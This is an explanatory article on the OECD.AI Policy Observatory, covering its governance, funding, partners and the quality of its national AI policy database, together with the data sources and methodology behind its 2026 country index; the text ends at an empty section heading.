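# The OECD.AI Policy Observatory: its policy database, data, tools, funding and limits

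## What OECD.AI is, who runs it and who pays for it

OECD.AI, or the OECD AI Policy Observatory, is a free public website about government policy on artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened it in February 2020. The OECD is a Paris-based body through which 38 mostly rich countries compare policies and agree on common standards. Officials can use the site to look up what other countries have done about AI. It also carries statistics, a blog, a monitor of AI incidents in the news and a toolkit for governments that are writing or revising a policy. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, run the site and answer to committees of government delegates. Those governments are the site's main funders and main intended readers, and many of its pages describe their policies.

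### The AI Principles

The site grew out of an earlier document. On 22 May 2019 ministers from the member countries adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which usually goes by the name of the OECD AI Principles. A month later the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. Its first half addresses everyone who builds or runs AI systems. The systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, be transparent and explainable, and be robust, secure and safe, and the people behind them should be accountable for how they work. The second half consists of five recommendations to governments, and the OECD later built its country index around them:

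1. Invest in AI research and development.
2. Foster an inclusive ecosystem for AI, meaning data, computing power, connectivity and ways of sharing knowledge.
3. Shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research into use, with room for controlled testing and rules that work across borders.
4. Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market.
5. Co-operate internationally, including on technical standards and on comparable indicators of AI activity.

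An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, not a legally binding one, and the organisation expects the countries that sign up to do their best to follow it. The wording here is also loose. Governments "should consider" long-term public investment and should adapt their rules "as appropriate". An index arranged under these headings can compare countries' activity in skills or research, but it can't easily show whether a government complied, because the text sets few tests that a country could fail.

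Governments revised the text in November 2023, changing the definition of an AI system so that it clearly covered generative AI, and again in May 2024, adding passages on misinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability and the ability to override or shut down a harmful system. The OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among the users of its definition, which is perhaps the Principles' most concrete influence. The Recommendation also required the OECD's digital committee to work on measurement, write practical guidance and provide a forum where governments could exchange information, and OECD.AI was the main response.

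### The launch and the site's present parts

The OECD launched the site in Paris on 26–27 February 2020, at the first meeting of its Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), an informal advisory group. Audrey Plonk, the OECD's new head of digital economy policy, who had joined from Intel the year before, told VentureBeat that the organisation could have put the Principles "on the shelf" and done nothing more, but that it wanted to give data to people who could use it. For example, she said, officials in a small country drafting a national AI strategy could look up what similar countries had done. Makiko Yamada, a vice-minister in Japan's communications ministry, said in remarks the OECD published after the launch that officials discussing a policy at home have to be able to cite comparable material from abroad.

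The OECD's launch brochure, *A platform to share and shape AI policies*, described four components: the Principles with guidance on applying them, pages on policy areas such as health and jobs, trends and data, and a database of countries' initiatives developed jointly with the European Commission.

The site has since grown well beyond that plan. The menu above its December 2026 blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* links to the OECD's database of national policies and initiatives, now called the Policy Navigator, and to "live data" on AI research, investment and jobs. It also links to the OECD.AI Index, which compares how far countries have carried out the five recommendations; AIM, which monitors AI incidents and hazards; and the AI Policy Toolkit. Other links go to a catalogue of tools and metrics for people who build AI systems and to the Hiroshima AI Reporting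 Framework, through which developers of advanced AI can submit reports on how they reduce risks. The remaining links go to the AI Wonk blog, the Principles and topic pages on subjects from computing power to health.

### Who runs it

The OECD's top body is its Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission. Below it, the Digital Policy Committee (called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024) handles digital matters. In 2022 that committee created a Working Party on AI Governance, or AIGO, to direct the work on AI. The OECD describes AIGO's delegates as mainly the officials responsible for AI policy in their own countries. AIGO also supervises the measurement and data work behind the site's statistics, so an official who runs a national AI strategy may also sit on the body that oversees how the OECD measures such strategies.

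Secretariat staff in the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Division, part of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, do the daily work. A report by Russo, Oder and colleagues lists Karine Perset, who presented the observatory at its launch, as the division's acting head. Plonk is now the directorate's deputy director.

Outside experts advise the staff. They are unpaid volunteers with renewable one-year terms, according to the network's terms of reference (OECD, 2024). Their groups meet online every six to eight weeks for about 90 minutes. Each member country may nominate up to two experts per group. Four recognised bodies, representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community, also nominate experts. The groups aim for full consensus but can accept "rough" consensus, meaning a broad majority of at least half the participants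 plus one. The groups cannot issue guidance in the OECD's name.

A merger in 2024 added a second set of governing bodies. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) had started in June 2020 as a separate group with fifteen founding members. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023, and GPAI's members could not agree on a new one. They extended the arrangement by six months and considered either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or combining with the OECD's own AI work, according to the concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024). They chose to combine, and in July 2024 the OECD (2024) announced an integrated partnership of 44 countries, which kept the GPAI name. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, and the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* now lists 46 countries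 and the European Union as members.

The merger mainly changed who has a say in OECD.AI. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, which are not OECD members, gained an equal footing with countries that are. The partnership's main working body, the Plenary, meets twice a year, decides by consensus and approves the programme of work. A Council of ministers sets the general direction, and a Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings. Business, unions and civil society take part in the Plenary as observers but do not help make its decisions. The two organisations also pooled their experts, who now number more than 500.

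The concept note sets less strict rules for databases than for reports. A report needs the Plenary's approval before the Secretariat can publish it with the GPAI and OECD logos. For a database or other online platform, the Secretariat drafts a proposal, presents it to the Steering Group and the Plenary, revises it, and shares it with the Plenary again for input before launch. Secretariat staff then update the platform themselves and keep the Plenary informed. On paper, governments influence the design of the site's tools, and staff are fairly free to decide its daily content, apart from the policy entries that governments submit.

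The older committees kept their role after the merger. When the Secretariat prepared the technical paper for the OECD.AI Index, published in February 2026, it took drafts to both AIGO and the Digital Policy Committee. The equal footing is also limited, because the budget the partnership approves for itself is part of the OECD's overall budget. The OECD's Council controls that overall budget, and countries outside the OECD have no seat on the Council.

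### Who pays

The OECD publishes how the organisation as a whole raises money and who has backed particular parts of OECD.AI, but it does not publish a budget or staff figure for the site.

The main source of funding is members' dues. The OECD calculates each country's share with a formula that takes account of the size of its economy, and the Council fixes the amounts within a two-year programme of work. Governments and others can add voluntary contributions for particular projects. According to the OECD's *Secretary-General’s Report to Ministers 2019* (2019), the budget that year was EUR 386 million, and voluntary contributions, mostly from public bodies in member countries, added about half that amount. Those figures are old and cover all of the OECD's work, but they show that project money is a routine part of its finances. According to the concept note for the GPAI merger, the Secretariat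 also relies primarily on the core budget for AI work, with voluntary contributions on top.

GPAI members that do not pay OECD dues owe a flat fee instead. The merger plan set this fee at EUR 20 000, down from the EUR 54 000 that members had paid towards the old GPAI secretariat, and the OECD puts it at EUR 20 500 for 2026. Eight current member countries are outside the OECD, and their fees would bring in at most EUR 164 000 a year, so the merger expanded the site's membership far more than its funding.

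The backers of three pieces of work are on record:

- The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropic funder, supported the OECD.AI Index. The OECD (2026) acknowledges a grant from it in the index's technical paper.
- Costa Rica, Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Italy, Korea, the French development agency and the Inter-American Development Bank supported the toolkit, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. "Support" there need not mean cash. Costa Rica, for one, hosted a workshop.
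- Germany has led and supported a programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills since 2020, by the OECD's own account. The programme has its own pages on OECD.AI but is a related project, and German money for it is no evidence of German money for the site in general.

The OECD gives no amounts for any of these. Outsiders can find out who helped with the index or the toolkit, but not what share of the site depends on earmarked gifts or which parts would close if a donor left.

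### How independent is it?

Governments pay for the site, supervise it and supply most of the entries in its policy database. The OECD presents some of this involvement as a strength. On the web page for its *AI Index*, it promises a "government-endorsed methodology". Endorsement makes the results harder for a ministry to dismiss, but it also means that the countries being compared helped choose how they are measured.

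The toolkit is a clearer case of government preferences shaping a product. In workshops and interviews, most of them with officials, participants repeatedly asked for a tool that would guide governments without ranking them, and the OECD designed it that way. The Secretariat does not check whether the example policies are effective, and it does not grade or endorse them. That choice is defensible, since officials may be more candid when they don't risk embarrassment. But the toolkit doesn't identify which national strategies failed, and OECD staff have little incentive to do so because their governing bodies work by consensus.

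The OECD's *Partners* page lists the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research institute whose AI laboratory provides live metrics, and five sources of data: Event Registry, Microsoft Research, Elsevier, GitHub and LinkedIn. Microsoft owns three of the five, Microsoft Research, GitHub and LinkedIn. The toolkit's AI component also runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with models from OpenAI. The OECD chooses among models within its Azure "allocations", but does not state in the toolkit's documentation whether it pays for them. Microsoft and OpenAI are both subject to the kinds of AI policy that the site records.

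The OECD says it forms such partnerships because companies and other outside groups do so much of the work on AI that "much information, data, and knowledge" lies beyond governments' reach, and because it wants to take all perspectives into account. The argument is strong for data. No statistical office has the information on job skills that LinkedIn has, so the site would lack that evidence without the company. However, a private firm decides what to share and could stop sharing it. The argument is weaker for computing, which the OECD could buy from several suppliers. In its documentation, the OECD gives practical reasons for its choice of models, namely performance, safety, speed and cost.

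Some safeguards exist, mostly for individuals. Experts in the advisory groups must exercise their judgement regardless of their own interests or those of the body that appointed them, and must report real or apparent conflicts of interest to the Secretariat and the group's co-chairs. The rule is fairly soft, because experts with a conflict have the option of stepping out of the discussion, and the Secretariat and co-chairs handle conflicts case by case. These terms do not cover companies that supply data or foundations that pay for projects. The OECD has a financial regulation on voluntary contributions and grants, and external auditors drawn from members' national audit offices check its accounts. Such audits can find misspent funds but are unlikely to reveal whether a donor's interests affected the choice of an indicator.

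The McGovern foundation helped pay for the index and had people in the expert group that advised on it. The OECD disclosed both facts. The group also included specialists from Stanford, Georgetown and the European Commission's research centre, and two committees of governments discussed the paper. A single donor would have had trouble steering that process. The influence of governments is harder to balance, because they take part at every stage and no outside body has a vote.

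## The database of national AI policies

Most entries in the policy database start with national contact points, officials whom governments appoint to report their AI policies to the OECD. A country can have more than one. Each entry describes one "policy initiative", which may be a strategy, a law, a funding programme, a public body or a government AI project. Contact points originally answered an online survey. The OECD replaced the database with the Policy Navigator in July 2025, but some current entries still consist largely of answers to that survey.

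### The original survey

In its guidance to contact points, last updated in February 2023, the OECD asked for initiatives under three questions:

- Which bodies co-ordinate AI policy across government and monitor how it is going?
- What is the government doing to carry out the five recommendations in the AI Principles?
- What is it doing about ethical problems that AI raises, such as those of fairness, transparency and accountability?

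For each initiative, the contact point chose at least one of 25 policy instruments, grouped into four clusters: governance, financial support, "AI enablers and other incentives", and guidance and regulation. For example, a new national strategy went under "National strategies, agendas and plans", and a rule on automated decisions under "Emerging AI-related regulation". An entry without an instrument was less likely to come up in searches. Contact points also stated the budget, the principles and policy areas concerned, whether private money was involved and whether anyone had evaluated the policy.

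The OECD's rules were fairly permissive. A data protection law or a quantum computing programme qualified as long as it mentioned AI or a related field. An official who couldn't answer a mandatory question could leave it blank and email the Secretariat. These rules made the survey easier to finish, but they probably let in some of the empty and marginal entries that an outside researcher later found.

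### The European Commission's part

The European Commission built the database with the OECD. It had launched its own monitoring service, AI Watch, in December 2018, and EU member states had committed to adopting national AI strategies, so the two organisations wanted much the same information from many of the same governments. The European Commission (2020) described the database as the first phase of a joint effort to keep their information consistent and up to date. Later phases were to bring AI Watch reports onto OECD.AI and improve data collection methods.

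The Commission's part in the Navigator is less visible. As late as March 2025, the old database page, the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), suggested a citation that included the words "powered by EC/OECD". For the Navigator, the OECD (2025) asks readers to cite OECD.AI alone. That doesn't prove that the Commission has withdrawn, and it still works with the OECD on monitoring. The Commission funded a study of how EU countries are carrying out the bloc's Coordinated Plan on AI, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*. The study, the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), used a separate survey and interviews with policymakers in 2024. So a detailed comparison required asking governments new questions, even in the EU, where the Commission had backed the database from the start.

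### What the Policy Navigator changed

The OECD first called the new version GAIIN, short for Global AI Initiatives Navigator. In the launch announcement, which the librarian Gary Price (2025) reproduced in *Introducing GAIIN*, the OECD promised better filters, faster updates and a record of who last changed each entry and when. In its own post on the launch, the OECD said its next steps would include simplifying the submission form and adding initiatives from the Coordinated Plan project.

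Contact points now submit entries through an updated form, and the entries appear on the site immediately. According to the OECD's documentation for the toolkit that searches the database, OECD analysts and contact points review entries, and contact points also take part in a validation round twice a year. A reader may therefore see a new entry before anyone has checked it. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a database whose entries often became outdated, but it is safer to check the government's own documents before citing a recent entry.

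Faster publication doesn't help when a government reports late. Canada announced its programme for AI computing power in its 2024 budget, but its contact point didn't add the entry, *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (OECD, 2026), until 28 April 2026.

Entries also no longer come only from governments. In July 2026 an OECD analyst added the OECD's *AI for Growth* (2026), an entry on a three-year, C$174 million Canadian programme to help smaller firms adopt AI. On the same day an analyst added another Canadian programme, which the OECD (2026) describes as funding AI projects through regional development agencies. Before releasing the toolkit, staff also found and uploaded missing initiatives so that each policy option would have some examples from different regions. These additions fill some of the gaps that contact points leave, but coverage now depends partly on which examples the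 toolkit needed.

A third route opened in early 2026, when the OECD's *Global call for ‘Governing with Artificial Intelligence’* invited governments to submit their uses of AI, and related policies and tools, by 20 March. Universities, companies and civil society groups could also submit if the public sector was closely involved or public servants were key users. OECD staff reviewed the submissions and promised to add the "top" use cases and policies to the Navigator.

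### What a reader learns from an entry

Canada published a new national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The OECD lists it on the Navigator's page for Canada, with a two-sentence summary, the start year and the country. The summary names the strategy's six pillars, including protecting Canadians, adoption by businesses and public services, and home-grown infrastructure. An official in another country can use this to decide whether to read the strategy.

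The listing has no figures. The strategy includes more than C$2 billion in spending, some of it on measures the government had already announced, according to the Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). White reports in *Canada launches AI strategy to advance digital sovereignty, adoption* that the government also aims to create more than 250,000 jobs and raise the country's AI adoption rate from 12% to 60% by 2034. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) added a commitment to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute's ability to evaluate models. The targets are probably the most useful part for outsiders, who can use them to check in 2034 whether the strategy worked.

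Full entries contain more information. The entry for Canada's previous strategy, the OECD's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2025), includes a long overview with five objectives, the ministry responsible, and fields for budget and evaluation. An OECD analyst last updated it on 25 November 2026, but two of the fields are still hard to trust.

The first is the budget. The text describes a contribution of C$125 million, while the budget field shows €7 million a year. The entry on computing power lists C$2 billion over five years as €268 million a year. At that exchange rate, C$125 million is about €84 million, or twelve years of spending at €7 million a year. The entry doesn't give a period for the spending, so a reader can't tell which number is wrong.

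The evaluation fields mark the strategy as evaluated and the results as not public, and no file is attached. But the consultancy Accenture and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which received the money, published an evaluation in 2020, as the trade and AI policy scholar Susan Aaronson reported in *Building Trust in AI* (2023). Unless the contact point meant a later, unpublished study, the entry is wrong on a point that the old database had right.

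Entries vary a lot in quality, even within one country. Canada's contact point broke the computing programme down into C$700 million for private data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and C$300 million to help firms buy computing time. By contrast, the Navigator's entry on itself, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), had only the words "To be determined" as its overview after an update in December 2025.

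### Counting entries

The database has grown about sevenfold since it opened:

| Date | Entries | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | more than 300 | nearly 60 countries | European Commission |
| February 2023 | over 800 | 69 countries, counting the EU | OECD |
| March 2025 | over 1,000 | 69 countries, territories and the EU | OECD |
| July 2025 | over 1,300 | more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | OECD |
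| June 2026 | 2,297 | more than 80 jurisdictions | OECD |

In the last of these periods, the total rose by about three-quarters while the stated coverage barely changed, so most of the new entries probably came from places already in the database. The staff uploads and the global call may account for many of them. The increase is therefore only weak evidence that governments were making AI policy faster.

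The entries also vary widely in scope. At the end of November 2026, the Navigator's front page showed 20 entries, and by a rough count eleven of them described a particular AI tool or service rather than a policy. These included a British program that writes up meetings, a Turkish system for marking exam answers and a Peruvian project built around a standard prompt for a chatbot model. The same page listed Canada's national strategy and an ordinance from the municipality of Escobar. The front page is not a random sample of the database. However, each entry adds one to the total, so a ministry that lists five small software projects has a higher count than one that passes a single major law.

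Governments also differ in how much they report. Aaronson (2022) counted entries by country in *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI*, a working paper that preceded the 2023 version. The EU had 58, the United States 55, the United Kingdom 50, Turkey and Germany 32 each, Colombia and France 29 each, and Japan 23. Colombia's higher count probably doesn't mean it was doing more about AI than Japan. OECD staff told her that some contact points list everything their governments do while others list less, and that contact points may not know what every agency is working on.

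The database can have large omissions. Aaronson found that only Argentina and Egypt listed their part in negotiating UNESCO's agreement on the ethics of AI, although many other countries took part in such efforts. Anyone who had used the database to measure international co-operation would have badly underestimated it.

Self-reporting probably biases the content of entries as well as their number. A ministry has more reason to publicise a launch than a cancellation or a disappointing result. The UK's entry on Consult, a tool that analyses replies to public consultations, includes the claim that early testing suggested it would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. That may be true, but the entry gives only the developer's account.

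### Aaronson's audit

Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, and her research assistant Emily Tyler went through the whole database between April and August 2022 and compared it with governments' own websites. Aaronson called the site "the world's best source" for information on public AI policy. Her main question was whether governments learned anything from the programmes they listed.

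The database then had 814 entries from 62 governments (61 countries and the EU). Thirty were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. Strategies were the largest group, with 174 entries, followed by 134 funding programmes. Only 56 were laws or regulations. Governments described 48 initiatives as evaluated, and Aaronson tried to find the evaluation for each:

- 27 had no link to one.
- Eight came with reports that did not test whether the programme had met its aims.
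- Three links led to error pages, and two led to government sites without the evaluation.
- One document, from Japan, was a scan that she could not translate.
- Three had no stated method, and she counted them as still in progress.
- Four were completed evaluations with a clear method.

Four out of 814 is 0.49%, the figure Aaronson used in her summary. Even that may be too high, because only one of the four evaluations was about an AI policy, the Pan-Canadian strategy, and the body that received the strategy's funding had worked on that evaluation. The others covered Genome Canada, which funds genomics research, Denmark's general innovation fund, and Norway's data protection authority as it stood in 2011. Aaronson judged all four useful and credible but none completely independent. She found no public sign that the OECD had used them to work out good practice, but said it might have discussed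 them in private.

She also searched titles for "trust" or "trustworthy", "responsible", "inclusive" and "ethical", and found them in 41, or about 5%. This test is crude because it leaves out Canada's binding directive on automated decisions, which has none of these words in its name, and includes Lithuania's bioethics committee. Aaronson acknowledged that the OECD itself counted 170 initiatives under its principles for trustworthy AI. The share depends on what one counts, and the 5% figure shows little more than how governments name their initiatives.

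She found other problems when she compared the database with national websites. Some links were dead, and she could find no trace of some activities that governments had reported, such as public consultations. The database had two Australian AI scholarship programmes for doctoral students, but Australia's own site listed one. Some entries long predated the current interest in AI. Italy's supercomputing centre had a start date of 1969, and Belgium listed a nanoelectronics centre from 1984. She could not tell what Simplex, a Portuguese programme to simplify administration, had to do with AI.

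The OECD saw an early draft and replied that most of the initiatives had started in 2019 and 2020, so it might be too soon to evaluate them properly. Staff added that they encourage countries to evaluate their own programmes and to plan early which data they will need. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes were decades old and that their governments had had years to develop a sound method.

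The OECD's point seems right for most of the list. Two or three years is short for judging a research programme, and Aaronson names few entries that are decades old. But timing can't explain why governments linked to no evaluation for 27 initiatives that they said they had already evaluated. Aaronson's headline figure is also limited because she could count only evaluations she could find through the database, and a government may have evaluated a programme without telling the OECD. The audit is therefore strong evidence that users of the database could not learn which policies worked, but weaker evidence that governments had not tried to find out.

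### What the redesign fixes

Some of the problems Aaronson found were in the database itself. The OECD published blank and duplicate entries, left dead links in place and let policies be labelled "evaluated" without a supporting document. She also found the categories unclear. Editors can fix all of these problems, and the Navigator makes this easier because entries now have dates, analysts can correct them, and contact points have regular opportunities to review them.

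The entry on the Pan-Canadian strategy and the Navigator's entry on itself both give 9 July 2025, around the launch, as the date they were added. The strategy was in the old database by 2022, so the date on older entries is probably when staff moved them across. Both entries are also labelled "national contact point", which is odd for an entry about the OECD's own website.

The questions have improved, at least for people who answered the OECD's *Global Call for AI in Government* (2026). Its form for policy initiatives required them to state whether a measure is binding and whether it is active, proposed, completed, discontinued or never started. They chose among 33 types of initiative. They also had to describe the results so far, how they were measured, and what had gone wrong. A candid account of what went wrong would be more useful to another government than most of what the old survey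 collected. But governments write this account themselves, in at most 1,000 characters, and the form has no separate question about budget or formal evaluation.

Governments are responsible for the remaining faults. The OECD can ask for evaluations but can't make a ministry carry one out, and submissions are voluntary. Analysts can add a programme that a contact point left out, if they hear of it. The OECD says examples are still fewest for lower-income and non-member countries. Staff may also find it harder to fill the gaps for these countries from public documents.

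No one seems to have repeated Aaronson's audit on the Navigator. The closest recent work is on a different database, STIP Compass, in which the Commission and the OECD collect science and innovation policies through a similar survey. In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026) took entries from six countries and tried to have a language model, GPT-4o, fill in the survey from the web pages that officials had cited. The share of entries with no link or too little text to use ranged from 25% for Germany to 47% for Türkiye. Some of those pages may have been hard for software to read, and the figures don't carry over to OECD.AI, but they suggest that missing evidence is a common problem when officials fill in such surveys.

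Where there was enough text, the model usually matched the officials on at least one category, and for a policy's target groups it did so in 95% of cases. That is a lenient standard, particularly as the model assigned nearly twice as many policy-instrument labels as the officials had. The two often differed on written objectives, with no overlap in about 36% of cases. The pilot cost €447 to run. A similar check could cheaply flag Navigator entries with missing documents or doubtful categories for an analyst to review, but it could not detect a policy that nobody had reported.

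## Data on AI research, investment and talent, and the country index

Governments supply most of the policy database, but the data behind the site's charts of AI activity, called "live data", comes mostly from companies and other outside organizations. The OECD lists sources for a dozen subjects, including news, software, university courses and web searches. The charts on research, investment and skills are the most relevant to the five recommendations to governments, and each has gaps that affect comparisons between countries.

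### Research publications

The main source on research is OpenAlex, a free database of more than 245 million academic publications. OpenAlex automatically labels each publication by topic, and the OECD uses those labels to identify AI papers. According to the OECD's methodological note, *OpenAlex*, a paper counts if it has a label under "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". A paper on computer vision or speech recognition counts only if it also belongs to one of those two fields. The OECD therefore considers its totals conservative.

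The next step is to assign papers to countries, which the OECD does by the institutions where the authors work. Take a paper with three authors at a university in Toronto, one at a university in Montreal and one at a university in Lyon:

- In the plain count, Canada gets one publication and France gets one, so a single paper adds two to the sum across countries.
- In the fractional count, which avoids this double counting, Canada gets 4/5 of a paper and France gets 1/5.
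- In the count of collaborations between countries, Canada and France share one. The second Canadian university makes no difference.

If OpenAlex has no affiliation for the author in Lyon, France loses its credit and the paper looks like a collaboration between two Canadian universities. If OpenAlex has no affiliations for any of the authors, no country gets credit. Affiliations are available for only about 51% of AI publications, and the OECD warns that its collaboration figures may be too low as a result. The same gap must lower national totals. It would also distort comparisons between countries if, as seems likely, some countries' papers lack affiliations more often than others'. Collaboration figures can also be too high, because a researcher with posts at two institutions can make a paper look like a collaboration.

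The OECD also sorts papers into low, medium and high quality, using citations. It divides a paper's citations by the coming year minus the year of publication. A score up to 0.828 is low, a score above 0.946 is high, and anything between is medium. These thresholds look wrong, because in 2026 no paper published since 2022 can be medium. A paper from 2023, for example, scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 (low) with three citations and 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0 (high) with four. Yet the OECD describes the middle group as everything between the first and third "quantile", which presumably means half of all papers. Unless the OECD rescales the scores in a step not described in the note, the quality charts are unreliable for recent research.

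The number of publications in OpenAlex dropped in 2024. The OECD attributes this to changes in how the database collects and processes records, not to a fall in research. Someone who looked only at the chart might conclude that AI research had shrunk.

### Investment and talent

For investment, the OECD uses data from Preqin, a company that sells data on private investment funds and their deals. These data are good for tracking venture capital, the money that funds invest in young private companies. To identify AI firms, the OECD has combined Preqin's industry labels with a search for AI terms in company descriptions. Because this approach depends on how firms present themselves, it can include a company that advertises AI but barely uses it, and miss one that relies on AI without mentioning it.

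Venture capital is also only part of AI spending. Deal data leave out public research grants and what large companies spend from their own profits on building data centres. This matters most for countries where the state or established firms do much of the investing. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) uses a different source, Stanford University's AI Index, which puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. According to the index, reported private investment in China is not directly comparable with state-backed finance there, and the same problem applies to a chart of venture deals.

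LinkedIn supplies the data on jobs and skills. Its members list their employers, skills and locations, so the company can estimate how common AI skills are in a country or industry. It can also use changes in members' locations to estimate whether a country is gaining or losing people with AI skills. But members decide what to put on their profiles, so a rise in listed AI skills may partly mean that more people think the term will help them find work.

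The data are weakest for countries where few people use LinkedIn, and for workers who have little reason to keep a profile. China is the most important case, because LinkedIn closed its social network there in 2021 and shut down the replacement jobs app in 2023. An apparent flow of talent between China and another country may therefore reflect who joins LinkedIn more than who moves.

Newer sources include OpenRouter for data on model use and Oxford Innovation for data on computing power. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models, so its data doesn't include requests that people send directly to a developer's own app.

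The OECD has published a method for part of the computing data. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted "cloud regions", the physical hubs where major cloud providers host their hardware, and identified those with specialised equipment for AI. They then grouped economies by the computing available in each. The method is practical because providers publish the locations of their hubs. But it covers only public cloud services from large providers, so it leaves out national supercomputers and the data centres that AI developers keep for themselves. It also assigns hubs by location, regardless of who controls them, so an American provider's hub in Europe counts towards the computing available in Europe.

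### How the OECD built the index

The cloud data also went into the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published on 19 February. The index covers the 38 OECD members and has five components, one for each of the recommendations to governments. The OECD divides each component into narrower parts, each with one or more indicators, for a total of 28. Some indicators come from the existing live data, and the OECD developed others for the index.

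The OECD originally planned a more ambitious index. On an earlier project page, it said the index would cover as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review of the AI Principles. It also wanted to assess whether AI was trustworthy and good for people and the planet. The index came out almost two years after governments updated the Principles. It leaves out the five principles for people who build and run AI systems, so a high score gives little information about whether a country's AI systems are safe or fair.

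The OECD describes four main steps between the raw data and the scores in its technical paper.

Not every country has data for every indicator, so the OECD fills the gaps with estimates, a method called imputation. Statisticians often impute a value by carrying forward an earlier year's figure or by using data from similar countries. Without imputation, the OECD would have to drop either the country or the indicator. However, if a country has many gaps, its score partly reflects other countries' data or its own data from earlier years.

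**Normalisation.** The indicators have different units, such as money, people and numbers of policies, and the OECD converts them to a common scale. The most common method for indexes of this kind is:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose the share of workers with some AI skill ranges from 10% to 60% across countries. A country at 30% would score (30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 0.4. If the leading country then rose to 90%, the same 30% would score 0.25. A country can therefore improve and still get a lower score, which makes the score a poor measure of progress over time.

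Anyone who builds a country index has to decide how much each indicator counts. Even equal weights involve a judgement, for example that co-operation with other countries matters as much as research.

The last step, aggregation, combines the weighted scores. With a simple average, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, penalises uneven results.

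### What the scores show

The OECD calculated the index for 2023 and 2024 and found large differences both between countries and between components, according to a summary from Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026). Tran reproduces the 2024 component scores for France and the United States and calculates the median for all 38 countries:

| Component | France | United States | Median |
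|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.345 |
| Infrastructure | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Jobs and skills | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Policy environment | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| International co-operation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The United States has about twice France's score for research but only equals the median for jobs and skills, even though it has most of the leading AI companies. One possible reason is that the jobs and skills component follows the recommendation on training people and preparing for changes in the labour market, which differs from employing the world's top researchers.

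France scores higher on international co-operation than on research, but this doesn't show that it is better at co-operation, because the median for co-operation is also much higher and France is only 0.01 above it. Its clearest strength is policy, where its score of 0.71 is 0.27 above the median of 0.44.

To see how the last two steps work, suppose that the five components count equally and that the total is a simple average. France's score would be:

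(0.37 + 0.61 + 0.39 + 0.71 + 0.60) ÷ 5 = 0.536

The United States would score 0.66, about 0.12 more than France. If jobs and skills made up half the total and the other four components shared the rest equally, the lead would shrink to about 0.08. With equal weights and a geometric mean, France would score 0.52 and the United States 0.64.

The order doesn't change in any of these cases. France leads only on co-operation, by 0.01, and ties on jobs and skills, so it could come out ahead only if those two components had nearly all the weight. Many other pairs of countries are probably much closer, and the choice of weights could easily decide their order.

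Robustness tests are meant to catch this problem by repeating the calculation with different choices and checking how far the results move. НРАТ reports that the OECD tested its index for robustness and sensitivity. An independent statistical check of a comparable project, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), found its framework coherent and robust, but its developers still warn that other reasonable assumptions may change some scores and ranks. Small gaps in the OECD's index are probably best treated as ties.

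### What the index can support

The interactive version that the OECD promised in February was online on 2 December 2026, with an overview, a page on the components, a profile for each country and links to much of the underlying data. The data had not changed since 19 February. This version is more useful than a single table because an official can look up which indicators explain a low score.

The OECD says the index is "not intended as a country ranking" and is not an absolute measure of how far a country has carried out the recommendations. That is sensible, but anyone can sort the countries by score, and a minister whose country does well has an incentive to do so. The OECD also advises care in comparing results from year to year, because the indicators and data may change. This makes the index less useful for tracking progress, which is one of its main purposes.

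Coverage is a more serious limit. China is absent, so governments can't use the index for the comparison many of them care about most. India is absent too, although Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, mentioned the index's release in his speech at the India AI Impact Summit, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. The OECD hopes to add the other countries that have signed up to the AI Principles and the remaining members of GPAI. That would bring in India but not China, which belongs to neither group.

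The scores are also dated, since they describe 2024, before many current uses of generative AI and many recent policies. Canada's June 2026 strategy, for example, can't affect its score. The drop in OpenAlex also falls in 2024. If it affected all countries equally, it would make little difference to normalised scores based on publication counts, but an uneven drop could move some countries up or down.

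Some of the indicators may also inherit problems from their sources. Any indicator built on governments' own reports will favour governments that report more, as the policy database does. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, researchers instead collect publicly available evidence that others can verify, but this method misses whatever a government does without publishing it.

### The index in a study of AI sovereignty

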